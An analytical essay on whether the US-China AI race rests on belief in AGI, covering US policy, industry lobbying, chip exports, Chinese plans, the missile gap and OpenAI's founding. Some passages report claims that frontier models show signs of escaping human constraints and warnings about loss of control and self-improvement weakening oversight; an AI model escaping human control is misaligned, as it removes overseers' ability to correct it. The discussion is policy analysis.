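Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, clearly rests its case for a race with China almost entirely on AGI. The former OpenAI researcher predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize AGI's importance, and he wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and energy to beat China. Ordinary rivalry gives a country reasons to want better AI than China's, but it does not make the free world's survival depend on a lead of a few months. After publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invested along the same lines.

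Dario Amodei made a related case in the same year without relying on the word AGI. *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became democratic, or face a superior military if they did not. The plan works only if the coalition gains a very large lead.

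In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's report, according to MeriTalk, and it included a role for the Pentagon.

This sentence is the critics' strongest evidence. In it, the commission names AGI, treats it as a threshold to race toward, and presents it as something a country can acquire, like a bomb. The commission also defined AGI inconsistently, as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and also beats the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first condition but not the second, so Congress would have been funding a race toward a goal with two different thresholds.

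Rivalry was still much of the motive. The commission's job is to examine relations with China, so it would probably have recommended something about AI even if nobody had coined the term AGI. The term gave the commission a target, but the commission offered no specific investment strategies, as Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

### Winning without AGI

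Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

The AI Action Plan followed in July. Its title includes the words "Winning the Race", and its first line puts the United States in a race for global dominance in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes this as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". That description fits the plan's title better than its measures, which include removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, getting government agencies to buy more AI and spreading American technology abroad. None of these has a point at which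 one country wins. The plan bases its case for them on general rivalry, though its language suggests a race with a finish line.

Several of Trump's officials rejected the AGI argument. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said winning meant the world running on American technology instead of China's. By 2026 Trump had shortened the case to the claim that whoever wins AI wins. That claim leaves winning undefined, so a believer in superintelligence and a chip exporter can both agree with it.

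### What companies asked for in China's name

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026) traces the technology industry's use of the China argument through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions and lobbying campaigns. It also draws on interviews with China specialists and compares what Americans say about China's plans with Chinese policy documents. It finds that companies have used the argument to support a wide range of requests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper with Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and a journalist who based the Transformer article on it. The table combines the paper's examples with one about Sacks from RealClearWorld's *The Real AI Race* (2025).

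| Who made the argument | What they said the race required |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Freedom to develop facial recognition |
| Scale AI and Palantir | A larger AI budget for the Pentagon |
| Opponents of a California safety bill, 2024 | No compulsory safety testing |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | Fewer controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data centre building and looser copyright rules |
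| David Sacks, 2025 | Chip exports to the Gulf |

OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal. Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the same premise, each in line with its own interests. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese developers who would like to buy more. This supports the incentive reply, since the companies seem to have started from what they wanted and added China afterwards.

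An argument can influence policy even if the person making it is insincere. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. If she is right, policymakers believe in the race, and people who don't can still invoke it to persuade them.

The article does not show how much difference the argument made. It collects cases in which companies mentioned China, without comparing them with similar campaigns that relied on jobs or innovation. Scale AI and Palantir won large defence contracts while warning about China, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But AI improved greatly in those years, so the Pentagon would have had reason to buy more of it anyway. The increase was also much smaller than the fivefold rise the 2021 commission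 had wanted.

These writers had also taken sides before they began. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about race rhetoric in a 2018 paper with Cave. In 2025 he wrote, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a race with China to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article discloses this. It also criticises the funder's own circle, naming two organisations that Open Philanthropy supported, RAND and the Georgetown think tank CSET, among those that seem to have shaped Biden's chip policy, so the funding does not explain the conclusions in any simple way.

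### Win first, regulate later

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, concentrates on the use of the race against regulation. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice": the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could, so a country should win first and tidy up later. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help. It would, he argues, only if three things are true:

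- a burst of speed produces a lasting lead;
- safety rules slow companies down enough to matter;
- getting to the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

He counters the first with a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Researchers measured lags of several months in 2026, which also suggest that leads are short.

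His evidence on the second is weaker. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases show that a well-run procedure is faster than a badly run one, but not that it is faster than having no procedure. His own example of Chinese AI regulation suggests that rules can slow companies down. A mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, which is longer than the average gap between the best closed and open models in early 2026. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, so the delay may have come from the rules being new.

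On the third point, Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI more likely, and that rivals soon obtain the same capabilities anyway. His case is strong as long as nothing irreversible happens during the months when the leader is ahead. Someone who expects AGI to arrive in those months and be decisive can accept all his figures and still prefer speed. Abiri recognises that the case for sacrificing regulation is strongest, and most speculative, when it concerns AGI. He replies that models leak and that a country that races without safeguards may lose control of what it builds.

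### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. It covered only the largest AI companies and a very narrow class of models, according to the AI Now Institute, but much of the industry fought it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

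The warning depends on Abiri's second assumption, which fits this bill poorly because the companies the bill covered were those best able to afford the tests. A voter who had never heard of AGI could still worry about China taking the lead, so the warning does not depend on AGI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the veto does not show that the China argument persuaded him, because opponents had also argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and openly released models.

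Witnesses in Congress used China differently in their arguments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia, cautioned senators against adopting China's regulations, saying a state-driven approach would harm the public. This is hard to reconcile with the website's argument, because if regulation holds companies back and China regulates heavily, China should be less likely to take the lead.

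By 2026 the China argument had spread to local disputes over data centres. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) calls China an "all-purpose bogeyman" for people who oppose slowing down. WIRED had reported that a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

Race framing can also lead to more regulation. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that it ties digital technology to national security, which encourages the government to keep foreigners out of the market and even to review and license American AI. A government that believed a model was a weapon would probably not let a company release it unexamined. The China argument that companies use against some rules may therefore help to justify others.

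### Denying chips or selling them

The order of events is the best support for the incentive reply. American companies and officials were invoking the race with China years before an official commission told Congress to race for AGI, and officials who thought AGI was a distraction kept invoking the race. If race framing had depended on the AGI argument, it should have faded when these officials rejected that argument, but they instead changed what counted as winning.

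Their new definition still rests partly on belief, because it assumes that countries which adopt American technology will stay with it. A 60 per cent share of the world AI market is better than 50 per cent, but neither ends the contest, so the race framing survived with little to define when a country has won.

The reply also claims that dropping AGI would change little, but chip policy is evidence against this. If AGI is two years away and will be decisive, every advanced chip sold to China narrows the American lead when it matters most, and no sales revenue could compensate for that. If no such moment is coming, the same sale earns money, takes a customer from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to stay ahead of China. In May 2025, Sacks cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell chips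 to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. That December, Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

The two administrations differed in much more than their views on AGI, so those views may explain only part of the shift towards exports. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift to commercial pressure, arguing that American technology firms had earned as much as they could under the export controls and looked for growth abroad. It adds that the controls were at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Either consideration could lead an official to favour exports, whatever they thought about AGI. Nvidia and other companies that wanted looser controls also had allies in the White House, whose senior AI appointees came from venture capital and the technology industry.

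A policy of denying China advanced chips doesn't require belief in AGI either. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, bases his argument on manufacturing capacity. He cites estimates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. That is about 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power. Chinese developers say the shortage limits them, so he sees chips as the obvious place to apply pressure. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily for fifty years could accept this argument.

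Three of the four possible combinations of views on AGI timing and chip exports therefore have supporters. Amodei expects very powerful AI soon and wants to deny China chips. Feith's argument for denying them doesn't depend on that expectation. Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near and favoured exports. Nobody discussed here expects decisive AGI soon and also wants to sell China the chips to build it. This suggests that people who expect decisive AGI soon will oppose exports, while others will decide on commercial and military grounds. The evidence comes from a handful of people, some of whom had money at stake.

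Descriptions of a single Washington strategy can mislead. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a strategy that treats AGI as a finish line, accelerates development as much as possible and denies China as many chips as possible. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's positions fit this description reasonably well, but the officials who opened chip sales to China kept only the acceleration.

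### Talking to Xi while racing him

Critics also hold that race talk prevents cooperation. Abiri argues that it reduces international agreements to statements of principle, and notes that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again. Samm Sacks told Transformer that she was in Shanghai for a conference when the Action Plan came out, and that a Chinese participant said its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but American rhetoric could plausibly prevent cooperation by weakening the people in China most interested in restraint.

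The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi Jinping tested the claim under unfavorable conditions. In the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, DeepSeek released a new model as part of China's push for self-sufficiency, and Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that originated in China (Zhang, 2026). At about this time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

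Xi visited Washington in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's new term for AI. The White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The visit produced little else on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

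Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump then told NBC News that he and Xi had agreed that some limits, at least minimal ones, would be good. Asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not gone into definitions, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported, citing Reuters.

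Race talk does not necessarily block cooperation. The United States, whose AI plan is titled "Winning the Race," agreed to talk with China and to set up a channel for communicating about accidents. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, during their arms race.

The results fit a weaker version of the claim well. Neither country agreed to slow down. A channel for discussing AI incidents helps both sides whether or not they are racing, since neither wants a malfunction to look like an attack. A limit on how fast companies develop AI would be different, and Trump rejected global rules that might impose one.

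Race framing is only one possible reason for Trump's refusal. He also opposes strict AI rules at home, American companies benefit from that position, and each country would struggle to verify that the other was keeping to a limit. These reasons would remain even if he stopped talking about a race. The Dialogue would be a better test of race framing if it considered a limit that slowed both countries equally, because only then would a government that believes in a single winner have something to lose by agreeing.

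## Whether China is racing toward AGI

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Xi Jinping's government believes the race to AGI will have a single winner, but they can study its published plans, what Chinese companies say they want to build, and how much money and computing power those companies have. "China is racing to AGI" could mean that Chinese companies want to build AGI, that they want to catch up with American ones, or that the state is mobilising to arrive first and dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner's case for a trillion-dollar American effort depends on the third claim.

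In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. They said the real race was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. Their argument about China is still fairly convincing for the Chinese government, but less so for Chinese companies.

### What the government has written

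The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to spread a technology through as many industries as possible. Its most urgent goals are to grow the economy and ease China's demographic problems. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and thought current methods were a promising step toward it but probably not enough.

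Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that China's leaders now care about AI far more than about any other technology. He thinks they see it as a tool for many industries, whereas Americans ask whether every new result means AGI is near.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The American commission of 2024, by contrast, wanted to race to AGI and acquire it. The Chinese wording sets no deadline, and Transformer takes it as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. Still, the planners presumably think general AI is possible, since they included it.

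The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, which complicates any count of mentions. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is the standard translation, but *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so the phrase can suggest software with many uses rather than a machine that equals people. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), published in July 2026 on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, uses the term in the stronger sense to report Elon Musk's warning that AI might escape human control once AGI exists. Readers therefore have to work out from context which sense a Chinese official intends.

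The ambiguity helps in judging whether the word AGI drives the race. If it did, a milder word should make the goal less attractive. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that he does not find the American story of one heroic lab opening a new era in most Chinese discussion. Yet several Chinese companies have adopted the goal. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test, but it does not support the idea that the English word is necessary to make the goal attractive.

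In November 2026 Qiushi itself printed a much more alarming essay, *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

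The essay shows that ideas about runaway AI have reached the Party's main journal, which makes it harder to say that Chinese officials think only about using AI in factories and phones. But Qing Yuan treats an intelligence explosion as a danger to everybody rather than a prize for whoever gets there first, and does not use the Chinese term for AGI. The essay also attacks unnamed countries for their export controls and for treating AI too broadly as a security matter. It recommends that governments start cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It does not call for slower AI development, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

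### What the companies want

Chinese companies are much more direct. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that his company works only on the main path to AGI and that its consumer and business products are by-products. He won't work on video generation because he thinks it has little to do with intelligence. Li and Wen obtained a record of the meeting, and one of DeepSeek's institutional investors vouched for it (*What Did Liang Wenfeng Discuss at His Closed-Door Meeting?*, 2026). DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the record (*DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*, EconoTimes, 2026).

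Liang's roadmap starts with models that reason step by step, followed by agents and then systems that keep learning after training. Ifeng Tech's *Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-Character Financing Meeting* (2026) quotes him as saying that such a system could develop its own next version. After that he expects a "singularity", followed by AI with a physical body.

Some of this sounds like Silicon Valley, but Liang is a clear case of someone who pursues AGI without claiming that the first to reach it will dominate. He describes progress as a staircase. He releases his strongest models for anyone to download, and he told the investors that history would discard anybody who tried to keep AI's profits for themselves. A company that is behind does have good commercial reasons to take this position, since free models win it users and goodwill.

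Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has similar ambitions. Its founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). His four priorities are long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and "extreme safety governance". By November he was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces it, a critical route to AGI, while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). Alibaba's leadership has also said that the company is pursuing AGI, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, says its goals are AGI and globalisation.

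Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that he thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. The 2026 statements support this view. He also says that these firms see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American labs' work on alignment and security. That makes them less likely to race for a decisive lead, but a firm that counts on others to solve alignment and security problems may spend little on them itself.

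Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI would be. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think real AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, progress will depend partly on robots and factories, which makes a sudden victory by one lab's software harder to imagine.

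### Money and chips

Funding for Chinese AI labs is growing quickly from a small base. A spring 2026 Transformer article put Zhipu's total fundraising at about $2 billion. On 9 July, Zhipu sold another HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) of shares and said it would spend all the proceeds by the end of 2027, according to *China's Most Anthropic-Like Company* (Zimubang, 2026). *Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Meeting with Investors Leaks* (Lin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June at more than 50 billion yuan (roughly $7.4 billion).

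These sums are large for young Chinese companies but small by American standards. They total about $11 billion, which is nine weeks of revenue for Anthropic, whose annual recurring revenue is above $65 billion. The comparison leaves out China's internet giants, which can spend far more than start-ups. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres.

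The same gap exists in computing power. Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips and a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power, which would mean a typical rival had the equivalent of about 400,000. He estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind, a longer lag than outside tests of Chinese models suggest. The gap is similar at the national level. Feith cites estimates that put Huawei's chip output for 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent of America's.

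A government that wanted to win at any cost would probably pool the chips it had. Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which it considers necessary for a serious state-led effort. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe policies that instead increase the supply of computing power and data to both large and small firms. However, the state's national AI fund did join DeepSeek's funding round, alongside Tencent, the battery maker CATL and others. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, so the round gave the state a stake in DeepSeek but did not turn it into a government project.

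### The case that China is racing anyway

A government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to announce it in an industrial plan, so the absence of one from AI+ is weak evidence that none exists. A large programme's use of chips would be harder to hide. If the state took most of Huawei's output, other Chinese developers would soon notice that their orders had stopped arriving. A smaller project could run unnoticed on imported chips, but it would be far behind the American labs. Rendall and colleagues also note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's leading companies still publish their models, although Beijing did block the sale of Manus to Meta.

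DeepSeek's small budget doesn't show that Liang wants a small one. He told the investors that he believes in scaling and that his models are no larger because he lacks the resources. He considers the software for Chinese chips good enough and says the bottleneck is how many chips the factories can make. American export controls therefore explain at least part of the spending gap.

The shortage may have shaped what Chinese researchers believe about AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that they imagine AGI arriving slowly through robots because China has factories and few chips, while Americans, who have plenty of chips, imagine it arriving suddenly through software. This resembles the Goal Lottery, in which people adopt a goal because of their circumstances. If she is right, China could become less patient when its supply of chips improves. Large sales of Nvidia's H200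 chips would test this, since Chinese labs would have to choose between using them to train much bigger models and using them to serve more customers.

A strategy of wide adoption can also become a race. Chinese firms are arguably ahead in industrial deployment and in adoption across poorer countries, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* American officials now define winning as a world that runs on American technology. Two governments that want the same customers are competing even if neither expects AGI. Countries can also race to adopt AI in their armed forces. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that whichever country brings new technology into war-fighting fastest will win, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone reaching AGI.

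A slower race does not make Beijing willing to stop, either. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Rapley expects Chinese officials to tell American officials that they are welcome to slow their own AI if it frightens them.

Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and catch up with American ones, and they would move faster with more chips. The evidence that the Chinese state is directing a race for a decisive lead is weak. American officials would be wrong to treat Liang's remarks as proof of one, because he was describing a company's research goal, not a national strategy. It would also be out of date to cite AI+ as proof that nobody in China wants AGI.

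### How a mistaken belief could start the race

Even if China is not racing, the United States could have reason to accelerate if it thinks China probably is. In RAND's game with the modest prize, a country that holds back gets 4 if its rival also holds back and 1 if its rival accelerates. A country that accelerates gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival also accelerates. If the United States puts the probability that China is accelerating at *p*, holding back has an expected payoff of 4 − 3*p* and accelerating has one of 3 − *p*, so accelerating is better once *p* is above one half.

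If the United States is 60 per cent sure that China is racing, it therefore speeds up. China sees this and now does better by speeding up too. US intelligence agencies then report, correctly, that China is racing. The officials who raised the alarm appear to have been right, and it is too late to find out what China would have done if the United States had not sped up.

With the large prize, both countries accelerate whatever they believe about each other, so a mistake about China's plans changes nothing. The prophecy can be self-fulfilling only with a smaller prize, one that a country would race for if it feared its rival but not otherwise.

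Countries can also come to fear each other without getting the facts wrong. In a security dilemma, one country takes steps to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure they are only defensive, and the rival's response makes the first country feel less safe. AI is prone to this because the same equipment has many uses. In satellite images, a data centre that runs factory software looks much like one that trains a frontier model.

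Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece by Edemilson Paraná in a Chinese state magazine, describes a loop in which American restrictions push China toward self-reliance, and Washington then sees Chinese advances as a reason for more restrictions and more speed. A state magazine has an obvious interest in blaming American controls, and Beijing had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before the October 2022 controls. Still, the controls gave Chinese companies that would happily have kept buying from Nvidia a strong reason to want domestic chips too.

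Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose it, it might cause a war, and people might lose control of the AI. They spend most time on loss of control, but their account of war best explains why AI makes a security dilemma worse. Analysts can't count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so each side may reach its own conclusion about who is stronger, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win. A hidden cyberattack could also leave a country confident in weapons that no longer work.

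Leaders may also fear that a rival's AI will be able to find their submarines or shoot down their missiles, which would leave them without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks cheap countermeasures would defeat even a very advanced system. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack. Taiwan adds to the risk, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China and the United States already disagree about its status.

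They think a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme is less likely, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They note that this disbelief reduces the risk of a preventive war but also makes governments careless about losing control. A leader who becomes convinced that superintelligence is real and decisive may instead take safety more seriously, or may decide that a rival must not get there first. According to Sheehan, Bessent already argues that it would all be over for the United States if it lost to China.

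Rendall and colleagues base their claim that China is not yet racing mostly on sources from 2025 and early 2026, before Liang's remarks and Tang's letter became public. That weakens their claim about Chinese companies but not their warning about what Beijing may do if Washington convinces it that a race is on. They also doubt that the United States has been racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

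Their most practical proposal is for countries to share methods for keeping AI under control, which does not depend on trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a rogue Soviet officer to launch one. A country could share AI control methods for the same reason. But some safety methods also make a model more useful, so a government deep in a security dilemma might refuse to share them.

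### The missile gap

The United States has raced against an imaginary lead before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik on a similar rocket. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

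In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated what Soviet industry could produce. Their figures look very different beside what satellites and later research revealed:

| Estimate or finding | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 estimate for 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 estimate for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| September 1961 estimate of launchers then in place | 10–25 |
| Number historians usually give for 1961 | 4 |

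The 1958 figures described what the Soviet Union could build if it chose to, but in public debate people treated them as a forecast of what it would build. Anyone who estimates China's AI programme from its engineers and factories could easily make the same mistake.

Before it had better information, the United States sped up its ICBM and Polaris submarine programs, put 60 medium-range missiles in Britain, and arranged to put 45 more in Italy and Turkey. In February 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. Seven weeks later Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

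The Soviet Union then did roughly what the Americans had feared. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the American lead, and by about 1970 his successors had more ICBMs than the United States. The mistaken estimate was only one cause of this build-up, since the two countries were already enemies, they had quarrelled over Berlin, and Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake. Kennedy's request after McNamara's briefing shows that a build-up can continue after the belief that helped to start it is gone. By then the armed forces had plans, manufacturers had contracts, and a president who had campaigned on the missile gap could hardly cut the programme.

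The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Khrushchev exaggerated his strength, whereas Beijing's plans play down AGI, so analysts who distrust official statements should raise, not lower, their estimate of China's pursuit of AGI. American satellites settled the missile question by photographing launch sites. They can photograph data centres but not the models inside, although anyone can download and test China's open models. A small real lead might also matter more in AI than it did in missiles in 1961 if AI speeds up AI research, since missiles don't help design other missiles.

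The most important difference is that AI companies have paying customers and competitors at home. Only governments wanted to buy ICBMs, and the United States would have had little reason to build a thousand of them without fear of the Soviet Union. OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic even if American officials learned that China had no interest in AGI.

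## AGI in the rivalry between AI companies

OpenAI began as an attempt to beat another American company, Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", run through a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, which became public after Musk sued Altman.

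### Fear of DeepMind

Musk clearly thought that somebody would win the race to AGI. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is dangerous in a race where safety is at stake, though it may be sensible in most businesses. In the Armstrong model, a leader who thinks its rival is closer takes fewer precautions.

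Fear of losing to DeepMind affected OpenAI's spending. Greg Brockman, another founder, asked whether OpenAI should keep its flat salaries, and Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind". On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's whole team. OpenAI raised everybody's salary by $100,000 the next day.

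The founders did all this mostly without the word AGI. Altman wrote of "general AI" in private, and he and Musk drafted opening lines for the public announcement about advancing "digital intelligence". The term appears in a later email to Musk, which Tech Emails lists among the court documents. Its writers shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that OpenAI should not give Musk the chance to become a dictator either. The founders had become wary of each other, as well as of Google, because they believed one person might win everything.

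Parties to a lawsuit have reasons to release some emails and not others, so the collection is not a representative sample. But Musk and Altman wrote these messages to each other years before the case, when neither had a product to sell or an official to persuade, so the messages are better evidence of what they believed than most speeches are.

Companies would have competed for AI researchers even without OpenAI. According to Brockman's notes on salaries, Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year, and Google and Apple were also paying heavily. OpenAI's founders accepted $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator. Financial incentives explain Facebook's offer, but they explain less well why several people turned down that kind of money to join a nonprofit with nothing to sell. Altman thought the mission motivated them.

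Fear that a single company would win the race to AGI led to the founding of OpenAI and, indirectly, of Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed. If the model is right, the people who worried most about one company winning made the race more dangerous by joining it, though they may also have made it less likely that one company would end up with all the power.

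### A promise to stop competing

In 2018 the same belief led OpenAI to promise restraint. It said in its charter that it was concerned the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

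This promise makes sense only if the race has a finish line. A car maker that has fallen behind does not offer Toyota its engineers, because there will be more cars to sell next year. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. In the Armstrong model, this amounts to zero enmity towards a careful rival, and a follower with zero enmity never gains by cutting its own precautions to get ahead. So belief in a finish line need not lead to haste, but it does when people also care a great deal about who crosses the line or do not trust whoever is in front.

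OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with another project that was close to AGI and help it instead, but OpenAI would judge which projects were careful enough to deserve that help. Its founders had not trusted DeepMind, the likeliest leader in 2018. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities until it stepped aside. Deciding when the promise applied was hard, because somebody had to estimate the odds of reaching a threshold that informed people define in different ways, and a company that preferred to keep going could always choose a stricter definition. The vagueness of AGI, which critics usually say feeds the race, therefore also weakened a promise to leave it.

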